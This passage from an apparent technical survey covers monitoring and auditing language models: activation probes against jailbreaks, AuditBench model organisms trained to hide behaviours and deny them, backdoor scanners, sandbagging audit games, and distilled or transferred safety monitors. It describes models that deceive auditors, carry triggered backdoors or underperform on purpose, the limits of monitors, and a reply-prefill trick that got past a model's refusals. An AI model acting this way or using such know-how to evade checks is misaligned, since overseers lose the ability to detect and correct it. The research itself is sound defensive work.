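| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small language model, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a language model | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

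The final system costs about 40 times less to run than one classifier for the whole exchange, but the probe accounts for only part of that saving. Replacing the single classifier with two language models in sequence cut the cost by a factor of 5.4, including a factor of 3 from a newer, better-optimized classifier. Replacing the smaller of the two models with the probe cut the cost by a further factor of 8. The small model had accounted for 77% of the cost because it read everything, and the probe costs almost nothing to run. The probe also sent only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage instead of about 10%, which nearly halved the remaining 23%. According to Anthropic, the final system would add about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, whereas its original classifiers, from 2025, added 23.7%.

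The refusal rate comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting December 1, 2025, which the system scored without blocking anything. Out of a million exchanges, the probe would escalate about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. If one exchange in 10,000 were harmful, at least 400 of those refusals would be mistakes. That is at least four mistakes for each correct refusal, far better than 100 to one. The original classifiers had refused 0.38% of exchanges, but the version with two language models refused slightly less than the final system, so the probe's main benefit was that it needed less computation.

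The red-teaming result is encouraging but weaker than it looks. Over an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that got similarly detailed answers to all eight questions. But if the final system had been as vulnerable as the oldest one in the table, 198,000 queries would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The absence of universal jailbreaks isn't conclusive either, because red-teamers in the bounty programme found none against the two-language-model version, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and substantial effort.

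It is also unclear how well Anthropic's probe handles very long conversations. In a separate test on saved jailbreaks, the researchers cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens. In live use, the probe keeps a running average that favours recent tokens. Google tried a similar average with a simpler linear probe, which flagged 13.6% of long harmless prompts. Anthropic's probe may do better because it reads more layers and uses a different training method.

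False alarms also depend on how cautious the developer wants to be. Anthropic deliberately set the cybersecurity classifiers for its later model Fable 5 to block more harmless requests than before. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the model's biology safeguards switched some harmless questions to a less capable model, and that an update in August 2026 cut biology-related switches by about 85%.

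### What a company hosting an open-weight model has to build

A company that hosts an open-weight model can do the same, but its serving software may not pass activations to a probe. *vLLM Hook v0* (2026) offers a plug-in because standard vLLM did not give access to activations. vLLM has since added a way to extract them. According to Schmitt-Ulms, the first version of this feature saves only the prompt's activations and writes them to disk, so it is better suited to collecting training data than to stopping a reply in progress.

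The company can add its own hook, a piece of code that copies the activations as the model runs, but a badly designed hook can slow the server a lot. *ProbeX*, an open-source project that runs probes on live servers, measured the slowdown. A standard hook only works with CUDA graphs turned off. These graphs let a graphics chip replay a recorded sequence of operations. With one request at a time, turning them off increased the time per token by 194% on vLLM and 76% on SGLang. A custom operation that works inside the recorded sequence added almost no time.

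Caching can also leave a probe without activations for some tokens. When many requests begin with the same text, such as a long system prompt, the server reuses stored results for that text and processes only the new tokens. On such a workload, *ProbeX* found that probes needing activations from throughout the prompt missed 94.4% of the prompt's tokens. Recomputing everything solved the problem but cut the server's throughput by more than half. A probe that reads only the last token of the prompt was unaffected. In principle, a server could also store the probe's scores with the cached text, since later tokens can't change them.

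The company then needs labelled examples of harmful exchanges and of harmless ones that resemble them, such as a student's question about a famous data breach. A few thousand can be enough to start with, as Google's training set shows. Anthropic generated its examples with language models, following written rules about what to allow. Its probe did no better when trained on the full set than on a quarter of it.

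Choosing a threshold for a very low false-positive rate takes many more harmless examples. Suppose the company sets the threshold at the highest score among m harmless conversations. To be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is at most α, it needs

m ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − α)

This gives 59 conversations for a rate of 5%, 299 for 1% and about 6,000 for 0.05%. The conversations must be independent and come from the same kind of traffic as the live service. In one of Gao's tests on agents, thresholds meant to keep the false-alarm rate to 10% produced rates of 19–20%. Another probe in that test had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 harmful cases at a threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

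A probe should be tested on whole conversations, each scored by the probe's highest output, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. With ten independent checks and a 5% chance of a false alarm on each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A probe that runs at every token makes thousands of checks, though the scores of neighbouring tokens are far from independent.

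Finally, the company has to test the probe again whenever the model changes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two open-weight models, then ran them on altered versions of the same models. Compressing the weights to lower precision reduced AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70. Probes for private information were the most fragile, while those that separate harmful requests from harmless lookalikes mostly kept working.

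The information usually remained in the activations, but the old probe no longer read it correctly. Duan ran the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new versions of the model and fitted a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, but a case counted as repaired if the probe recovered half its lost AUROC or its AUROC rose above 0.70. A probe repaired to that standard may not be good enough for live monitoring, so the company should keep its labelled data to check the repair and retrain the probe if necessary. Moving to a different model is a larger change than any Duan tested, and the company should expect to train a new probe and choose a new threshold.

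## Which audits need the weights?

A probe on live traffic looks for behaviour that its builders can already describe and illustrate with examples. An auditor often can't describe what to look for, because nobody knows whether the model has a hidden flaw or what that flaw would be.

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors can't audit a model properly if they can only send prompts and read replies. Auditors can't try every possible input, so they test the ones they think of and miss flaws that appear only under unusual conditions. They also can't examine the parts of a service separately, for example to distinguish a refusal by the model from a block by a filter. And a developer who knows the tests can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying problem. According to Casper and colleagues, white-box access also lets auditors use gradients to search for harmful inputs,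 interpret activations, and fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities.

Their paper drew on separate studies of each technique. Later experiments have tested different kinds of access on models with known flaws.

### Thirteen sets of tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing tools on 56 model organisms. Each is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or cheating on programming problems by hardcoding the test answers. Each behaviour has four versions, two trained on conversations that demonstrated it and two on 40,000 documents that described it. The researchers then trained every model not to confess, either with examples of good denials or with a stronger method that also penalized confessions. In a blog post on an earlier version of the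 work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts before this step and about 2% after the stronger method.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. In all 13 configurations, it could chat with the model and set the model's system prompt, and in 12 of them it had one more tool. The agent ended each run with ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behaviour. The agent audited each model 16 times in each configuration.

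| Extra tool | How it works | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent only chats with the model | 35.5% |
| Petri | The agent reads transcripts from another auditing agent's tests of the model | 30.9% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or raw completion | The agent writes the start of the model's reply, has the model write the user's next message, or has it continue plain text with no chat format | 34.5–35.0% |
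| Prefilling with an auxiliary model | A second model writes many varied prompts and returns all the results | 51.6% |
| User sampling with an auxiliary model | The same | 53.2% |
| Raw completion with an auxiliary model | The same | 58.0% |
| Five white-box tools, on average | The agent sees or changes activations | About 35% |

Three of the white-box tools translate activations into something readable. A sparse autoencoder splits them into separate features that people can label, the logit lens converts a middle layer's vector into token scores, and an activation oracle describes activations in words. The other two push the model towards honesty or towards confessing by adding a steering vector, a direction in activation space that stands for a concept. The honesty vector had the lowest success rate of any tool, at 22.3%. Without it, the white-box average would be 38–39%, slightly better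 than chat alone.

White-box tools helped mainly on easier targets. They raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker denial training, but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models with the same denial training. On models with the stronger denial training, the agent's success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the tools than with chat alone.

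Much of the best text tool's lead also comes from how the researchers built the models. Raw completion with an auxiliary model succeeded in about 85% of runs on document-trained models but only about 31% on conversation-trained ones. A model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour can easily produce another when it continues plain text. A model that learned a bad habit from training rewards would have no such documents to reproduce, so the overall success rate of 58% probably overstates how well the tool would work on it. On the hardest models, which combined conversation training with the stronger denial training, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

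Sheshadri and colleagues classify the three best tools as black-box because the agent reads only text. But raw completion and user sampling require control over the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A chat API normally adds those markers itself, while someone who runs an open-weight model controls them, so these text methods may be easier to use with the weights than with an ordinary API account.

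### Evidence that the agent didn't use

An agent can miss a behaviour even when a tool gives it the right evidence. On a model that hardcodes test answers, the sparse autoencoder listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That was a strong hint, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and didn't find the hardcoding.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it affected text tools too. The agent never used raw completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without an auxiliary model. Other tools distracted the agent. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions of faults they didn't have, and the agent followed up these false leads. When given Petri's summaries, the agent questioned the model only about a third as often.

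The low scores of the white-box tools are therefore weak evidence that activations lack useful information. A more capable agent than Haiku 4.5 might use the tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. But access to activations is of little use until someone builds a usable tool from them, and the team's autoencoder and oracle tools needed several rounds of filtering. An outside evaluator with a few weeks inside a company could spend much of that time building such tools.

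Two of the hidden behaviours show where each kind of tool is strong. One group of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. On the easiest version, chat alone identified this in 1 of 16 runs, the sparse autoencoder in 8, the activation oracle in 14, and prefilling and raw completion with an auxiliary model in 15 each. Another group praised the work of Anthropic researchers uncritically. No white-box tool helped find this behaviour, but user sampling succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs because the models wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic. The tools that translate activations used 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't trigger the behaviour. Hollinsworth's probe had the same limitation when it missed the Bird Labs model's denials to free-tier users.

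AuditBench tests only part of the case for deeper access. It includes no gradient-based search and no fine-tuning of the suspect model, and all its main results come from narrow changes to one base model. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Minder and others in which an agent compared a model's activations before and after fine-tuning. The agent identified the subject of the fine-tuning data much more accurately than agents that could only prompt the model. That comparison requires the original model as well as the suspect one.

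### Testing for bias by changing activations

Sometimes an auditor knows which property to test but can't easily write inputs that isolate it. For example, the usual text-based test of whether a model's credit decisions depend on gender is to change the applicant's stated gender and compare the results. But the model may ignore the stated gender and still infer gender from other details, such as occupation.

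Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, change the model's internal representation of gender instead:

1. They collect texts with varying associations with gender, which need not have anything to do with credit. The model's own output probabilities determine how strongly each text counts as female or male.
2. They weight each text's activations by that score, after subtracting the average for neutral texts, to get a steering vector v for gender.
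3. They remove explicit mentions of gender from the loan applications, or make them neutral.
4. While the model reads an application, they replace the activation vector h at one layer with h′.
5. They measure how much the credit decision changes, and average this over many applications.

The replacement in step 4 is

h′ = h − ρv̂ + λv

where v̂ is v scaled to a length of 1, ρ is how far h already extends in that direction, and λ sets the new strength of the signal, from −1 to 1. For example, if h = (3, 2), v̂ = (1, 0) and v = (2, 0), then ρ is 3. Setting λ to 1 gives (2, 2), and setting it to −1 gives (−2, 2). The other number, which might represent income, stays at 2. If the probability of a "good" credit rating falls from 0.70 to 0.55 between these settings, the decision depends on gender even though the application's text hasn't changed.

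Cyberey and colleagues tested simulated decisions in criminal trials, credit scoring, college admissions and medical diagnosis. Using their method, they consistently found that predictions depended substantially on protected attributes, including where the text method suggested little or no bias.

Steering can put a model into a state that no real application would produce, so sensitivity to the vector doesn't prove that real applicants get unequal treatment. Cyberey and colleagues reduced this risk by scaling the vector to the range of gender associations the model shows on ordinary text. They also changed the applications' text in a different way and found bias that the original text method had missed. This makes the steering result more credible. It also means that a text-only auditor could have found the bias, though they would have had to think of the right change to the text, which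 steering doesn't require.

The method doesn't require gradients or a copy of the weights. An auditor could send a vector to the model's host, which would apply it and return the changed decisions.

### Does the model have a backdoor?

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An attacker can plant one by adding poisoned examples to the training data. An auditor is very unlikely to type the trigger by chance, since a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²⁵ possible triggers of five tokens.

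*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues) avoids this search by looking for the attacker's output. Suppose the attacker trains a model to answer "Click this link for more information" whenever the trigger appears. The model also learns that each word of the sentence follows the one before. If an auditor asks an ordinary question and starts the reply with "Click", the backdoored model tends to complete the attacker's sentence even without the trigger, whereas a clean model's continuation changes with the question.

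BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the reply to 20 harmless prompts. At each step, it averages the next-token probabilities over the prompts and extends the sentence. The score is the average probability along the way:

Q = average over t of P̄(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where aₜ is the token at step t and P̄ is its average probability over the 20 prompts. BAIT flags the model if the best sentence scores above 0.9.

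Always choosing the most likely next token can fail to recover a planted sentence. One model's planted sentence began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We", the average probability was 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". When the choice is unclear, BAIT checks one token further ahead. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so BAIT chose "have".

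On 122 open-weight models, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98, while five methods that searched for the trigger and target together averaged about 0.61. Those five methods needed the model's gradients and BAIT needed only output probabilities, so the choice of what to search for mattered more than the level of access. Shen and colleagues also poisoned three OpenAI models through the company's fine-tuning service, and BAIT flagged all three using only the top 20 output probabilities.

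An API customer would still need log-probabilities and a way to write the start of the model's reply. The scan would also take 640,000 requests to try 32,000 possible first tokens on 20 prompts, before it moved past the first token. Someone who runs the model can finish much sooner. The scan took about five minutes for Llama 2 7B and 40 minutes for Gemma 7B, which has a vocabulary eight times as large.

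BAIT assumes that the attacker wants roughly the same output every time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues observed that backdoored models produce a fixed target with abnormally high and consistent confidence, which they call "sequence lock". A backdoor that inserts vulnerable code falls outside BAIT's scope because vulnerable code has no single wording.

### Recovering the trigger

An auditor with the model files can look for the trigger itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take advantage of the fact that poisoned models often memorize the poisoned examples. Their scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and samples what comes next with 510 different settings. The output often includes poisoned training examples, complete with the trigger. The scanner picks out strings that recur, cuts them into short candidates,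 and puts each candidate in front of a few harmless prompts. It then calculates

L = γL_attn + δL_ent + ζL_div

where γ, δ and ζ are weights and a lower L is more suspicious. L_attn measures how much attention the prompt's tokens pay to the candidate, which is low for a real trigger because the model processes it almost separately. L_ent mainly measures the entropy of the reply, which falls as the model settles on the attacker's output. L_div is based on the log-probability of the reply the model would normally give, which falls when the trigger displaces that reply. Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

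The entropy and divergence terms need output probabilities, while the attention term needs values from inside the layers. The scanner uses no gradients and trains nothing. It found 36 of 41 backdoors that produce a fixed output and five of six that make a model write vulnerable code, with no false alarms on 13 clean models. It often doesn't need the exact trigger, since part of one can be enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model, a single token of a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

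Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two other scanners, BAIT and *ICLScan*, on their fixed-output models. *ICLScan* puts a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model adopts it. This needs only text access, but the auditor has to know what the real backdoor does.

| Poisoned model | Number | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
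| Distilled Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

BAIT's percentages don't correspond to whole numbers out of 6 or 12, so its runs may have covered a slightly different set of models. The comparison also used models that suit the new scanner, with fixed triggers and no attempt to evade it. Although the scanner can search without knowing the target behaviour, its final check requires some idea of what harm to look for. For the coding models, Bullwinkel and colleagues used a program that counts security flaws.

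Memorization isn't guaranteed either. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested the scanner on their own backdoor and found only weak evidence that the model had memorized the poisoned examples. Their proposed method needs no memorized examples. They fine-tune a public model, which they assume is clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, because ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger. The auditor then runs both models on a larger set of prompts and reads the prompts where their activations differ most.

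One of their backdoors makes the model quote Voldemort when a user is obsessive about Harry Potter. The difference on prompts with this trigger was 204 standard deviations above the average for harmless prompts, compared with 3.7 for near misses. Another backdoor responds only to users who both say they work for the federal government and ask for a policy position. For that backdoor, the figures were 7.0 and 3.7. The method works only if some of the auditor's prompts resemble the trigger, and the researchers deliberately added a few groups of such prompts. The method needs the suspect model's activations but not its weights, because it fine-tunes the other model.

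Someone who wants to disable a backdoor has to be able to change the activations. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Sparse autoencoder features could identify triggered prompts almost perfectly, but the features that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed the switch.

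### Checking one input at a time

A customer of a hosted model may be unable to scan it but can still check individual answers. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, do this for language models that classify text, such as a moderation system that labels comments as toxic or harmless. They ask the model for a label and a short reason, then measure how far the reason has drifted from the input:

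D = 1 − max(G_words, G_clause)

G_words is the share of the reason's content words that also appear in the input, and G_clause is how similar the reason's wording is to that of the closest clause. Suppose a film review says "the plot was dull and the acting wooden" and also contains a trigger for the label "positive". If the model explains the label with "an uplifting, heartfelt story", the reason shares no content words with the review, and D is 1. For an honest reason such as "dull plot, wooden acting", D is 0.

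The customer needs 256 clean examples to set the threshold but doesn't need to know the trigger. With thresholds meant to flag 5% of clean inputs, the check beat every other detector Liu and Zou tried, across two 7-billion-parameter models, five datasets and four common attacks. It is less effective against an attacker who also trains the model to give convincing reasons. A follow-up that asks for quotations and reclassifies parts of the input recovers some of the lost effectiveness, using up to 11 queries in all.

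This check can't show that a model is safe to release, because a backdoored classifier gives ordinary labels and reasons until someone sends the trigger. BAIT and Bullwinkel's scanner are meant to determine whether a model should be used at all, so they need more than its answers to everyday inputs.

### Is the model hiding an ability?

A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. If its mistakes look like those of a weaker model, the transcripts contain nothing suspicious. A developer could then release the model with too few safeguards.

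*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that the UK AI Security Institute ran with FAR.AI and Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which ones were sandbagging and on which tests. Cedar, built from Llama 3.3 70B, imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B unless the input contained a secret string of tokens. Oak, also built from Llama 3.3 70B, underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three did not sandbag. Baobab tended to use double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages, and Yew was the 8B model with extra layers that did nothing.

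The table shows the blue team's estimate of the probability that each model was sandbagging. An estimate counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for an honest model.

| Model | Truth | Without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
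| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

In the first phase, the team spent up to 160 person-hours reading transcripts, varying prompts and using deception probes. It got one of five models right and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy. Full logits would probably not have exposed Cedar, because the red team had trained it to match the small model's whole probability distribution as well as its words. The probes flagged Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, and the team didn't trust them enough to act on the results.

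In the second phase, the team had 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models. It trained a model repeatedly on a stronger model's correct solution to one problem the model had failed, then ran the test again. One example is unlikely to teach a weak model much science, but it can get a capable model to stop failing. Cedar scored higher after this training than it had with its password, and the team confidently identified it.

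The team still got only two of the five right. It ran out of time before it could train Oak on the hacking challenges or train Yew at all. The researchers later found that one demonstration would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The size of the gain is therefore a poor measure of how much a model was hiding.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so it remained under suspicion. The team kept whichever round of training gave the highest score, which tends to inflate honest models' gains too. These false alarms matter less to an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model could be, because that auditor can fine-tune the model and use the higher score without deciding whether the earlier failures were deliberate. Taylor and colleagues recommend that, for now,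 developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging.

The demonstration has to come from the test in question. Training on other tasks worked on Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but not on Oak. Training the models not to refuse requests didn't help with either. This method might need only an API that accepts training examples, since the auditor never has to see the weights.

Taylor and colleagues warn that a model that underperforms to protect its own goals might resist the training, so it may be harder to unlock than a model locked with a password. The method also needs correct solutions to train on, which the auditor or an available model must be able to produce.

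## Can a distilled monitor or a surrogate model replace missing access?

An auditor needs the cooperation of whoever runs a suspect model to read its activations or fine-tune it, but has full access to a monitor on their own server. A company that gets only text from a closed agent can pass the text to an open-weight model and read that model's logits and activations, or retrain it. Access to the monitor's logits can help. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) had the open model Qwen3-32B judge whether agents' actions were correct. They compared its written confidence score, from 0 to 100, with the log-probability of its one-word verdict. The log-probability had the higher AUROC on five of six datasets, by 0.09 to 0.18.

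Better access to the monitor can help only with evidence that is in the text. A signal that exists only inside the monitored model is a harder case.

### Training a small guard on a large guard's judgments

A distilled monitor is a small model (the student) that learns to reproduce the judgments of a larger one (the teacher). A common training loss is

loss = (1 − λ) · KL(p ‖ q) − λ · [c ln q(unsafe) + (1 − c) ln q(safe)]

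where p is the teacher's probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", q is the student's, and c is 1 if the example's label is harmful and 0 if not. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, the second pulls it towards the label, and λ sets the balance. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the label is harmful. If the teacher gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9 and the student gives it 0.6, the KL divergence is 0.23, the label term is 0.51 and the loss is 0.37. If the student also said 0.9, the loss would be 0.05.

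In *HarmAug*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) used this loss to distil Llama Guard 3, which has 8 billion parameters, into a classifier with 435 million. The harmful requests in their dataset weren't varied enough, so they had a language model write 100,000 more. The model usually refused until they started its reply with "I have an idea for a prompt:", which raised the success rate from 13% to 97%.

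On one test set, the student used 0.6% of the teacher's computation per token and cost about a quarter as much to run. Its average F1 over four benchmarks was 73.6, compared with 70.8 for the teacher. A student can score higher than its teacher because it also learns from the dataset's own labels. Those labels probably explain most of the lead here, since a student trained without the extra requests scored 72.7.

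In this experiment, the student did best when the researchers rounded the teacher's probabilities to 0 or 1. People usually argue for distilling probabilities because they carry more information than a verdict, since 0.6 and 0.9 both count as "unsafe". Given this result, an operator may be able to distil a guard that returns only verdicts.

da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, trained students on verdicts alone. Llama Guard 3 labelled about 97,000 prompts in eight hours. The researchers then tested the students on 5,761 harmful and 600 harmless prompts that the teacher had not labelled.

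| Model | Parameters | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Time per prompt on an ordinary processor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (teacher) | 8 billion | 73.6% | 4.8% | Seconds |
| Qwen2.5 student | 0.5 billion | 70.8% | 3.8% | 128 ms (compressed version) |
| DistilBERT student | 66 million | 77.1% | 10.3% | 24 ms |

The DistilBERT student caught more harmful prompts than its teacher but flagged twice as many harmless ones, so it isn't clearly the better detector. The teacher was better at naming the type of harm in plainly worded prompts. Harmful examples were a minority of the training data, and when the researchers stopped giving them extra weight, the share of harmful prompts that one very small student caught fell from 49% to 26%.

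A student can also inherit its teacher's errors. Lee's student and Llama Guard 3 both failed on harmful requests written as numeric character codes. Further training on 25 examples fixed most of the student's failures, but Llama Guard 3 still performed poorly. A student trained only on a guard's verdicts would probably also miss the politely worded requests that the guard missed in Karne's tests.

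Distillation can also preserve what a guard already does well. Karne retrained Qwen3Guard on softer wordings and penalized changes to its scores on harmless requests, using the KL divergence between the new guard's verdict probabilities and the original's. Varying the weight on this penalty from 0.3 to 10 changed the detection rate for harmful requests by at most four percentage points.

All these students save computation, but they don't replace missing access, because their teachers also take only text as input. Even *FedDetox* (2026), which trains a phone-sized student on Llama Guard's logits, has this limit. Those logits score the text and don't measure the internal state of the model that wrote it.

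### Could a student learn a score that it can't see?

A more ambitious goal would be for the student model to predict, from text alone, a score that normally requires deeper access, such as the margin between compliance and refusal words or the output of an activation probe. Someone with full access would record the scores for many conversations and train the student to predict them from the text. People with text-only access could then use the student.

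Park and colleagues left developing distilled monitors for API users to future work. Nobody seems to have published one since, whether trained on logit margins or activation scores.

The closest published work predicts whether a model's answer is correct. Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Pinocchio*, trained a model on responses from seven language models. It predicted the correctness of new responses from those seven with an AUROC of 0.862, and it also worked to some extent on 13 models it had never seen. A text-only version with 0.8 billion parameters did as well as the largest. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) similarly aims to estimate a closed model's uncertainty from the text it returns. Both results are encouraging, but a refusal margin may be harder to guess than whether an answer is wrong, which a reader who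 knows the subject can often tell without knowing anything about the model's internal state.

In one case, no information stands in the student's way. For a fixed model, the logits at each step depend only on the text so far, apart from small rounding differences:

uₜ = f(x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where x is the whole input and the y's are the tokens of the reply. The activations also depend only on this text, so a student that sees all of it could in principle learn any score computed from either. The difficulty is that f is the model itself. A small student can only approximate it, and may do so worst on the rare inputs that matter most.

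If the model has open weights, the auditor can compute the real scores by running their own copy on the transcript, and a student would only save compute. With a closed model, usually only the developer can collect the training scores, unless the API still accepts token biases. In that case, an auditor could measure the margin for 10,000 replies, at about 30 requests each (300,000 in total), and train a student to monitor the rest.

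The argument fails as soon as the score depends on something outside the visible text. Let s be the true score, x the text the student sees and g(x) its prediction. The lowest average squared error that any student can reach is

min E[(s − g(x))²] = E[Var(s | x)]

which is the variation in the score among cases with the same visible text. Suppose a service uses two hidden system prompts equally often, and the same conversation has a margin of 5 under one and −3 under the other. The best prediction is 1, which is wrong by 4 every time. Neither more training data nor a larger student would help.

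Hidden reasoning causes the same problem. A model may consider refusing in one run but not in another, and still give the same reply in both. A student that sees only the reply has to give both runs the same score.

The student also fails when the model is updated, because it keeps predicting the old model's scores. The text still determines the new scores, but someone with access to the updated model has to collect them and retrain the student.

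Using one student for several models adds another ambiguity, because the same text can have different scores depending on which model wrote it. In an extreme case, the two organisms of Hollinsworth and colleagues gave the same denial, which was a lie from one and true from the other, so a text-only student could not distinguish them. Identifying the source model to the student would let it learn that one organism's denials are false. But this would only reproduce what its trainers already knew about that organism, and the student would have no basis for scoring a new organism's denials.

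### Moving a probe between models

A probe can also be a distilled monitor. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) had models reply to prompts, used Llama Guard 3 to label the exchanges, and trained probes to predict those labels from the replying model's activations. Such a probe needs far less compute to run than the guard.

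Normally a probe works only on the model it was trained on, because each model has its own internal coordinates. Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes between two models whose vectors had the same length, and the probes did no better than chance. Their solution is to describe each text by its distances from a fixed set of other texts, called anchors. They join the activations from all layers into one long vector g and measure the angle between the vectors for a text x and an anchor a:

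angle(x, a) = arccos( g(x) · g(a) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(a)‖) )

With 600 anchors, every text becomes a list of 600 angles, whatever the size of the model. Suppose one model represents a text as (1, 0) and two anchors as (1, 1) and (0, 1). The angles between the text and the anchors are 45° and 90°. If another model represents the text as (0, 0, 2) and the anchors as (0, 2, 2) and (0, 3, 0), the angles are the same, so a probe trained on the first model's angles also works on the second's.

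The researchers trained probes on a pool of six models. They tested each probe on the other models in the pool and on three models from other families, using prompts from two datasets. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Where the probe runs | BeaverTails | Toxic-chat |
|---|---|---|
| The model it was trained on, ordinary probe | 0.965 | 0.886 |
| The model it was trained on, with anchors | 0.949 | 0.875 |
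| Another model in the pool | 0.864 | 0.836 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.792 | 0.876 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.630 | 0.726 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.575 | 0.669 |

Within the pool, a transferred probe kept about 85% of its advantage over guessing without any labels from the new model. It lost more on the share of cases caught at a 10% false-positive rate, a measure closer to how an operator would use the probe. Changing the dataset as well as the model lowered the AUROC to between 0.65 and 0.80.

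Results outside the pool are uneven. Those on BeaverTails are very uncertain because these newer models gave unsafe replies to only 1.0–4.8% of prompts, which would be two to ten cases in a test set of 200. Transfer can fail even when the new model contains the information a probe needs. In a separate test, a transferred probe for mistakes in mathematics fell to an AUROC of 0.52 on GPT-OSS 20B, while a probe trained directly on that model reached about 0.78. An operator would therefore need some labelled examples from the new model to check whether the transferred probe works.

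This method saves labeling, but it still needs access to the new model's activations for every text it checks. Even so, an outside evaluator could use it to develop a probe on open models and ask the developer of a closed model to run the probe on its own servers. The developer would process the anchors once, run the probe and return the scores without handing over any activations.

The AUROCs also measure agreement with Llama Guard 3, not with people's judgments of harm. Anyone who has the text can run Llama Guard directly and get the label the probe is meant to predict, so a customer with text-only access would lose little except speed by not having the probe.

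### Scoring an agent's actions with a second model

A surrogate reader is an open model that reads another model's transcript, so that its own probabilities or activations can serve as the signal. It needs no training to reproduce anyone's scores. Zhao and colleagues built one for agents that call tools or write code. It receives the conversation, the descriptions of the available tools and the proposed action, and produces up to four scores:

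- The verdict is p(YES), the yes-or-no score that Gulati and Wunder used, for the question of whether the action is correct.
- Teacher forcing is the average log-probability that the surrogate gives to the values in the action, such as an account number or a date.
- Request-PMI (pointwise mutual information) is the log-probability of those values minus their log-probability when the user's request is removed from the prompt.
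- Tool-choice competition compares the function that the agent called with similar functions it could have called.

Because of the subtraction, the third score is low for values that are likely whatever the user asked. Suppose a user wants a refund for order 4417. The surrogate gives the currency "USD" a probability of 0.85 with the request and 0.80 without it, a difference of only 0.06 in log-probability. It gives 4417 a probability of 0.9 with the request and 0.001 without it, a difference of 6.8. If the agent had written 4471 by mistake, with probabilities of 0.004 and 0.001, the difference would be only 1.4, and this lower score would identify the order number as the value to check.

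The best score depends on the kind of mistake. The table gives AUROCs for separating correct actions from wrong ones with a 32-billion-parameter surrogate.

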